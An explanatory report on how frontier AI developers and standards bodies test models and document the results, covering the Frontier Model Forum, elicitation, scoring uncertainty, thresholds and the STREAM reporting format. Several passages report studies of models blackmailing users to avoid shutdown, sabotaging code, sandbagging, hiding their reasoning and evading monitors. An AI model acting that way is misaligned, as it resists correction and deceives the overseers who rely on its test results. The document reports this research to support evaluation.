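# Cross-company standards for AI model evaluation and documentation, and the limits of self-governance

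## What are cross-company AI standards, and who writes them?

Cross-company AI standards are shared rules and methods that competing AI developers use to test their models and report the results. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models that are among the most capable available, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each of these companies tests its own models for dangerous abilities and publishes its own account of the results. Since 2023, several of them have also tried to agree on common testing and reporting methods, mainly through a non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

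Without common methods, results from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two developers each announce that a new model carries a low risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. Readers can't tell from the announcements alone which model is safer, because the companies may have run different tests. One may have given the model written questions about virology, while the other watched novices work in a laboratory with the model's help. One may have tested the model as customers get it, while the other spent weeks training it not to refuse requests. The companies may also define "low" differently. It could mean that the model's help falls below a fixed level of expertise, or only that it is no more dangerous than the help rival models already offer.

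How much of its ability a model shows in a test depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and fine-tuning (further training) that the testers use. For the August 2025 paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model it was releasing for anyone to download and alter, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers gave it web browsing and practice on tasks related to creating threats. The altered model still did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which was below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy. This is a more thorough test than putting questions to the finished product, but OpenAI still judged the results by its own standard.

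Developers also have no agreed way to set such pass marks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a choice between a static baseline and a dynamic one, which moves with the risk that other models already pose. A static baseline gives consistency, but it can hold back a careful company while less careful rivals continue. A dynamic baseline stays current but invites what the FMF calls "risk creep", in which each developer measures itself against the last release, so every increase in risk looks small while the total grows. In June 2025 the FMF considered the question open.

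### Tests, reports and rules

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss was one. A benchmark is a narrower test with fixed tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so different people can run it on different models. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, in text and images, about solving practical problems in virus experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it with a grant from a research fund that FMF members support.

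Two companies can run the same benchmark with different tools and different numbers of attempts, so their results are seldom comparable. One solution is for a single outsider to test every company's models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the same researchers run the same attacks on each new release and keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data. On its test of chemical-weapons safeguards, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. These figures measure only the safeguards, not how much chemistry help either model could give someone who got past them.

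A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders rely heavily on these documents. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026), the FMF's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used hacking benchmark. His source was Anthropic's own system card of April 2026. He also warned that many public cybersecurity benchmarks are close to saturation, the point at which so many models score near the top that the results no longer separate them. Someone therefore has to keep replacing shared benchmarks.

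A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which safeguards it will apply for which dangerous capabilities. The "High" level mentioned above comes from OpenAI's, which is called the Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing safety frameworks, and by April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted twelve major developers that had published one.

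A standard is an agreed rule or method that several organisations apply repeatedly, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A benchmark is a measuring instrument. It becomes part of a standard when somebody attaches a rule to it, such as a requirement to run the test in a particular way and publish the score, or to reach a given score before release. A minimum baseline is the lowest level of testing, reporting or protection that a standard requires of every participant. FAR.AI, a research group that tests models, proposed one in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls it a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". It consists entirely of defences that developers already run in their products, but FAR.AI cannot make any company meet it.

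### Product, process and disclosure

Standards also differ in what they govern. A product standard sets requirements for the model itself, such as that its safeguards must withstand a stated kind of attack. A process standard covers the developer's conduct, including which tests it runs, when it runs them, and who inside the company can stop a release. A disclosure standard concerns what the developer must tell the public or the authorities.

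In the example of the two biology results, a disclosure standard would make both companies state their tests, their effort and their pass marks. Readers would then see that the results were not comparable, but disclosure alone would not make them comparable. A process standard could require both companies to use similar tests and effort. Only a product standard could bar the sale of a model with a given result unless it had stronger protection. Agreement probably gets harder from disclosure to process to product standards, because a disclosure rule can embarrass a company that lags behind, while a product rule can stop it from launching a model.

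The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has worked mostly on process and disclosure. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among the group's aims. A March 2025 brief on biology tests sorts results into those suitable for the general public, those for trusted experts only, and those a company should keep private. The FMF came closest to a product standard in a May 2025 brief on a biological threshold, which is the point at which a model's abilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards, but the word "may" leaves the decision to each developer.

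### From self-governance to government rules

The same written rule can have very different force depending on who backs it, from a single company acting alone to the state.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | One company | The same company | Nobody outside it, apart from customers, investors and the press |
| Industry self-regulation | Companies jointly | Each company, or a body they set up | That body, if the companies give it sanctions |
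| Supervised self-regulation | A private body, with a government agency's approval | The private body, under the agency's eye | The private body; the agency can overturn its decisions |
| Government rules | A legislature or agency | An agency, sometimes with outside auditors | An agency or the courts |

A safety framework that no law requires is pure self-governance, since the company that wrote it can also rewrite it. The FMF's guidance is industry self-regulation without sanctions. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, is close to that. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it.

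Supervised self-regulation depends on a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes rules for its industry and disciplines those who break them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can set aside its penalties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly modelled a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA. However, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would have no government oversight, which would make it industry self-regulation as the term is used here.

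California, New York and the European Union already have laws governing frontier AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the first year of California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Whether these laws apply to a developer depends largely on how much computing power went into training its model. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU and ten times higher, 10²⁶, in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A model that falls between the two thresholds can therefore be subject to requirements in the EU but not in California.

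Real arrangements mix these forms. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines from those that do not, but each developer still writes most of its own framework. External oversight, meaning checks by a party the developer does not control, can accompany any row of the table, and either a company acting alone or a regulator can hire an auditor.

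### The bodies that write AI standards

The FMF is the main joint body of the frontier developers. MLCommons is a broader consortium of companies and academics. It became known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, and now also publishes AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chatbots give harmful answers.

Formal standards organisations work more slowly and draw on more countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and national standards bodies vote on them. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring or medical devices. These standards are voluntary, but if the European Commission accepts one, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply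 with the matching part of the Act.

Two government institutes, neither of them a regulator, matter most for tests of frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It tests models and writes guidance, and many frontier developers voluntarily share information with it, as Meserole told Congress. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British science ministry. It runs its own tests, including one of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and publishes methods that others can reuse. For example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) gives developers a set structure for arguing from evidence that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

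The last group on the list is evaluators such as Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which can write a test and publish the scores without any company's agreement. This makes them faster and more independent than a joint body, but their influence depends on whether developers, customers or governments take notice.

These bodies also contribute to one another's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists comments the Forum sent to NIST in September 2024 on a draft about the misuse of AI models, and a year later on another about testing methods. Government guidance may therefore include ideas that developers first worked out among themselves.

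### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and Meserole listed the same six members in June 2026. The members don't include xAI or Nvidia, both of which signed the Joint Commitment, or any Chinese developer. A good share of frontier developers have therefore taken no part in what the FMF's members agree on.

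To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. This test is deliberately loose, so companies slightly behind the leader can qualify. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, show that it has a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside research and evaluation. These conditions set a minimal baseline for process and disclosure, but they do not specify which tests a company must run or what result should stop a release.

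Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, far less than any member spends on a single large model. The board has one representative from each member company, most of them in policy or public-affairs posts, and no outsiders. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement at the launch, the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", and the 2024 version of *Our mission* repeated the promise. By September 2026 that page mentioned only the board of member companies.

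The FMF does its technical work in four working groups, or workstreams, which cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. The biology group, for example, held bi-monthly meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies, who discussed how an attacker might use a model, how to test for that, where to set thresholds, and which safeguards help. Those meetings informed three short papers, called issue briefs, that the FMF published between December 2024 and May 2025. One classified the types of biology test, and the other two, described above, covered reporting and the threshold. A series of longer technical reports, which began in April 2025, covers how companies put safety frameworks into practice.

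By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, and the FMF introduced its report on testing for dangerous capabilities as "a snapshot of current practices". The documents are tentative, and none of them binds a member. The membership conditions require a company to take part in workshops and activities and to help pay for the FMF's safety work for at least three years. They do not require the company to adopt what the workshops produce, and they set no penalty for ignoring it. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities, but Meserole describes that as voluntary too.

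The newest joint product is a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) presents it in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, which security specialists use to rate software flaws. The FMF argues that without a common scale, organisations may judge the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on less dangerous jailbreaks. It released the first version in November 2026, with public comments open until 21 December. It still has to test whether different assessors using the scale give similar ratings.

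## Which parts of model evaluation can competing developers standardise?

To evaluate a frontier model, a developer has to define its terms, decide which harm to test for, choose tasks, bring out the model's full ability, score the answers, compare the score with a threshold, and decide whether to release the model. Competing developers have come closest to agreeing on terms and good scoring practices, and have agreed least on thresholds and release decisions, where a common rule could stop one of them from launching a model.

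The main account of common practice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks, and whether it can do AI research by itself. The Forum wrote it to describe the field, not any one company's methods. In five of the seven sections, the Forum says developers may adapt the approaches to their own circumstances.

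### Terms and threat models

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share names for three kinds of assessment. In a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests for a specific skill that most would-be attackers lack, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, it acts out a large part of an attack using safe substitutes. For example, novices might attempt a series of laboratory steps with and without the model's help, and researchers would compare their success rates. A relative assessment takes days, and a bottleneck assessment takes up to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations need so many people and resources that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

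Outside the FMF, the vocabulary still varies. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. The network notes that others call the single set a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". NIST also uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation". A glossary can fix these differences, because companies don't lose business by changing their terms.

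However, companies that use the same terms can still run different tests. Two developers can both run a bottleneck assessment for biological weapons but look for different bottlenecks. Each chooses them based on its threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and where an AI model would help them. FMF members broadly agree on the main areas of danger and the need to consult specialists, but each works out its own scenarios.

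The evidence for choosing between scenarios is weak. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts may misjudge which step is hardest for an attacker. A model that is bad at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Developers also tend to test one model at a time, but an attacker could combine two models with different strengths. Detailed scenarios are also sensitive, because attackers could use a precise account of what stops them.

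### Choosing the tasks

Public benchmarks are the easiest tests for competitors to share. The Frontier Model Forum lists several that developers commonly used in 2025, including LAB-Bench for practical biology research, WMDP for weapons-related knowledge, and SWE-bench for fixing bugs in real software. Such tests often measure danger only indirectly. A cybersecurity exercise, for instance, usually covers a few isolated parts of a real attack.

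Tests closer to the real danger are harder to share. A good set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone trying to make one, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive datasets and details of successful jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). However, outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. Companies could exchange them privately, but a developer that held a rival's questions could also train on them. Developers could instead let independent evaluators see what the public can't, as Anthropic has begun to do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping some safety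 information private.

Shared benchmarks also become less useful over time, and SWE-bench did so quickly. In February 2026, ten months after the FMF had listed it as a test of autonomous ability, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of its tasks, had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault would have raised scores and the second lowered them, so it was unclear whether the benchmark overstated or understated what models could do.

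A standard that names a particular benchmark could therefore be out of date within a year. A rule that requires only a new test, still hard enough to distinguish the best models, would last longer, but each company could choose its own. The FMF has not taken on the job of approving new tests and retiring old ones.

### Elicitation

A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, in which case a low score would be poor evidence of what the second model can do. The International Network therefore separates the scoring of answers, which should always follow the same criteria, from the way testers obtain them. Testers should keep the prompt fixed when they want to know how well each model responds to it, but they may need to adapt it to each model to find out what each can do at its best.

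When testing for dangerous abilities, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) generally want to know the most that a realistic attacker could get out of a model. Some keep versions that rarely refuse requests, because attackers can often get round refusals. The FMF says the effort put into testing should depend on the attacker's money, skill and alternatives, but it does not specify hours, attempts or budgets. Better tools may appear months after a release, so the FMF suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

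The network's guidance is more specific about procedure. Testers should divide the tasks into three separate sets. They use a handful, perhaps two to five, to explore the model's behaviour, and a larger tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, to try out prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score and don't look at them beforehand. Otherwise they may choose settings that happen to suit the questions they report on, which the network calls "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The network also asks testers to record how long they let the model reason, which safeguards were on, and which provider ran the model, since a model's performance can vary between providers' systems.

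Competitors could adopt these rules without revealing much. It would be harder to agree on how much effort to put into bringing out a model's hidden abilities during a test. Each company knows its own models best, and developers probably have commercial reasons to keep some of their methods private, because the same methods may also improve a product.

### Scoring and uncertainty

The number of attempts a model is allowed can alone change its result completely. The International Network recommends shared scoring criteria, checks of AI graders against human judgement, and a measure of uncertainty with every result. The Frontier Model Forum is more permissive, saying that results "may include" error margins.

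If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, it will solve about 65% of the tasks at least once in ten independent attempts, because its chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In general, if the chance of success per attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, a measure known as pass@k. Applying this formula to a whole test assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solved a tenth of the tasks and never solved the rest, its score after ten attempts would still be 10%. Most real tests probably fall somewhere in between, so readers can't convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score without the results for each task.

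The number of tasks also matters. If a model solves 10 of 100 tasks in single attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate is roughly 6% to 17%. If it solves 100 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%. Good elicitation practice can widen the interval for small tests. If a company sets aside only 30 of its 100 tasks for the final score and the model solves 3 of them, the interval is about 3% to 26%.

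Suppose two companies agree that a model needs stronger safeguards if it solves 20% of the tasks, but forget to agree on the number of attempts. Both then test this same model honestly.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
| Tasks solved | 10 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| 95% interval | 6% to 17% | 55% to 74% |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

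Both reports are accurate. Their intervals don't overlap because the companies measured different things. Which measure is more useful depends on the threat model. A hacker who can test attacks on a copy of the target system will see which attempt works and can discard the other nine. Company A's test more closely matches the situation of a novice who can't tell a correct laboratory method from a wrong one and has materials for only one try.

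The companies could disagree even if both allowed one attempt. With a threshold of 15%, one might report that the model fell below it, at 10%, while the other might report that it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of ability, because the interval reaches 17%. A standard could settle this by fixing the number of attempts and stating whether the average or the upper end of the interval counts. Using the upper end would be more cautious and would give developers a reason to run more tasks.

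### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public developer interface and compared them with four of its own models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so they would not interrupt the tests. The companies wanted to see how the models tend to behave in difficult situations, so they did not try to estimate the likelihood of real-world harm.

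OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions best when a user tried to talk them out of it. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated scenarios 100 times each to see whether models would break rules and lie about it. Neither company's models did clearly better overall.

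Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models had mixed results. VentureBeat reported that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, meaning its behaviour was closer to what its developers intended. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons.

These results don't amount to a ranking. OpenAI's testers had found the persuasive conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed them to Claude. This may have made Claude look stronger than it is, since its weaknesses could lie elsewhere. The products also differed. OpenAI's models accept a separate layer of instructions from software developers, which made them more resistant in a test where users tried to get a maths tutor to give away answers. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left that layer out of the main comparison.

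Grading also caused problems. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. An automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower marks than o3 and o4-mini, but staff who read the answers concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader often marked an answer as a failure when the model had steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing outright.

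Anthropic's half of the exercise with OpenAI had similar problems. VentureBeat noted that it left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's testing tools best supported. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, the tools may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and Claude models did much of the scoring.

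The exercise was still useful, because each company saw its models in situations its own staff had not devised. The companies also did not have to agree beforehand on tasks, elicitation or thresholds. OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and suggested that more standardised testing software would make future rounds easier.

A year later, the two companies had come close to agreeing to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Researchers can also test several companies' released models without such a deal. In 2025, one group reported that models from across the industry, including Anthropic's, would blackmail a user in some simulated scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with cases of frontier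 models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The team included staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Studies like this can reveal a problem that several companies share, but they don't establish a common test because the researchers choose the scenarios themselves.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are a poor guide to a model's behaviour if the model acts differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that spontaneous sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test, did not yet appear to be a significant risk. By July 2026, the International Network had listed test recognition among the common problems for evaluators. It asks them to report any case where a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers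 don't yet have a reliable way to measure that.

Written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI described a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. This finding weakens the FMF's earlier reassurance about deliberate underperformance, although the research tasks were not capability tests.

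A test that finds no misbehaviour is hard to interpret. The UK AISI found no sabotage of research when it tested three Anthropic models. It cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it estimates a high chance of success, and that the tests might not catch this.

The network warns that models trained on a benchmark's format, and not just its questions, may score higher than they would on unfamiliar material. If every company used the same format, models would probably also recognise it as a test more easily. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing on what to measure and report while varying the scenarios, but the results would then be less comparable.

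### Thresholds and release decisions

Tests play a similar role in the safety frameworks of all Frontier Model Forum (FMF) members, but the members still have no agreed way to set pass marks. For biology, the FMF suggests human expertise as a reference point. If novices using a model perform far below someone with a PhD in virology, a developer may conclude that an important barrier remains. The FMF acknowledges that this assumes the danger becomes unacceptable only near expert level.

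In a relative assessment, a company avoids the question by relying on an earlier decision. A new model passes if it is no more capable than one the company has already judged safe, and has the same safeguards if that model needed any. But companies with different older models will have different pass marks, and any mistake in the first judgement carries over to later models.

Threat simulations provide more direct evidence, but the FMF found no consensus on how to turn their results into an estimate of real-world risk. A developer would need to know how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed outside the laboratory. It would then have to decide how much added risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by more testing.

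The FMF describes a process for deciding whether to release a model but doesn't name any result that should always stop a launch. Most developers keep the team that tests a model separate from the team that builds it. Typically, a designated person or group has the authority to stop a release and takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk. Those decision-makers must also be able to weigh the company's other priorities, which leaves room for commercial pressure. Some developers begin a limited release while tests continue if early results suggest little danger.

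### How shared practice enters formal standards

In 2025, NIST invited comments on an outline for an AI testing standard. The outline was part of its Zero Drafts project, which prepares early texts for standards bodies to develop. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) replied that September, arguing that general-purpose models need their own guidance. Testers know roughly what can go wrong with a system that only looks for pneumonia in X-rays, but they can't list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

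The FMF then asked NIST to put guidance for these models in a separate appendix and to draw on the FMF's technical reports, especially those on capability and third-party assessments. It also recommended contributing the draft to the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. If NIST and the committee agreed, methods that a few American companies had described to one another could become part of an international standard.

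These companies have more experience of testing frontier models than almost anyone else, so NIST has good reason to listen to them. However, the FMF had presented its capability report as a snapshot of a fast-changing field, which is a weak basis for a lasting rule. The FMF also goes beyond measurement when it recommends that the standard explain how to assess marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If those tools include rival AI models, the baseline shifts as those models change, a problem the FMF itself had linked to "risk creep" three months earlier. The standard could then present a choice about acceptable risk as a testing method. NIST is free to reject the advice, and others can submit comments.

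Governments have also been working on common principles among themselves. The International Network set out eight areas of consensus in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should state what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in normal use, and set up the test accordingly.
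- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they used.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and tests should reflect real-world conditions.
- Tests should take account of different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

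Some of this matches the industry's own work, such as the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks. None of the eight principles contains a capability threshold or criteria for when a company should hold back a model.

The network also left five questions open. Its members had not settled whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how harm could occur, since some tests only measure general ability. They were also unsure what to prioritise with limited resources, how much information to share, and how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone. The fifth question was how flexible a report template should be, which the STREAM reporting standard also addresses.

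By July 2026, individual institutes had published answers to some of these questions. The UK AISI reports that the French institute, for instance, advises evaluators with limited resources to work out which results would change a decision, start with tests that use few resources, and investigate further only if those tests find something.

The network's detailed guidance of July 2026 covers only automated tests, in which software scores the answers. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It also refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The network's members plan to work on agents next. FMF members use several of the omitted methods in bottleneck assessments and threat simulations, which they need most when a model may be dangerous.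 The guidance best suits relative assessments, which are usually sufficient only for models behind the frontier or barely ahead of earlier ones.

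## What can a shared documentation format require, and what do developers report?

A shared documentation format can require a developer to state which tests it ran, how it ran them and what it concluded, but it can't ensure the tests are good. The leading developers already publish long reports with their models, but each leaves out details that another includes, so outside researchers have written common checklists to find the gaps.

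### From model cards to system cards

The system card descends from two proposals by machine-learning researchers. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that anyone who releases a dataset should publish a "datasheet" on where the data came from and what it is suitable for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document meant to tell possible users what a trained model was for and whether it worked equally well for different groups, such as men and women or older and younger people.

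Frontier developers now use these documents mainly to justify a release. A system card still informs customers, but it also contains the developer's argument that a model is safe enough to launch with its existing safeguards. System cards have become longer as a result. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's 2026 releases, reports that the card for that release is more than 200 pages long. Meanwhile, the documents serve their original purpose less well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers rarely report frontier models' results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time.

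Anthropic's long-format *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company added a list of corrections. The card had printed "Mythos" instead of "Fable" on several figures and given the wrong effort setting for Fable's best result on one benchmark. In the next version, 5.1, the two names refer to the same underlying model, with extra filters on Fable, so the wrong name could mislead a reader about which safeguards were on.

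In the 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests. This kind of information is useful to a government deciding how much to worry about a company, though it would not have helped someone using a model card in 2019 to choose an image classifier.

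### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities when no such standard was in wide use. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include staff of Stanford, SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates frontier models) and GovAI (a research centre on AI governance). The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities.

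The format began as a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, had used to analyse developers' reports. Three of the authors separately extended it to cover omissions they had noticed in recent reports, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two real reports with a near-final version so that the authors could fix wording that readers interpreted differently. The authors also wanted the format to add little work for safety teams that had already run a careful test, and they changed or dropped criteria that experts considered too sensitive to answer in public.

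The result has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat each test concerns, the scores that would show the model has or lacks that ability, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
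| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to bring out its abilities |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the test, who they were and what help they had, or else why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
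| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast for the near future, the time staff had to consider the results, and any serious disagreement |

No single test has to meet all 28, because some of them are alternatives. A developer that gives a human baseline, for example, doesn't have to explain why it has none.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of times the developer ran the test. A report scores 1 point if it meets all of the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and otherwise nothing. Reviewers score the criteria separately for each test, except for the interpretation group, which they can score once for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues think a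 report that falls short of full marks on any applicable criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently.

One of the standard's invented examples illustrates its criterion on threshold scores. A developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, which is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower probably can't help much in a laboratory. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further tests. Readers need this explanation to tell whether a score of 58% is reassuring, and the advance registration to tell whether the developer chose 60% after seeing the result.

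Developers get credit only for information in the report itself, even if they or the benchmark's designers published the same detail elsewhere. This saves readers from searching through other papers, but it can also make a developer look more secretive than it is. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

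STREAM's first version does not cover human testers' attacks on safeguards or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It offers only preliminary advice on those studies, although it says they can reflect real risks more closely than benchmarks do. A developer could therefore get full marks and still report little about its most informative tests.

### Three reports against one checklist

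Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write STREAM, soon applied it to real reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* scores the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 (for its Opus 4 model) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to meet the standard. They were also among the most detailed available, so other developers would probably have scored worse.

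Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently, though only one initially scored Gemini's. All three then discussed every score, voted on the few they couldn't agree on, and invited each company's safety team to object. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable even with a detailed rubric.

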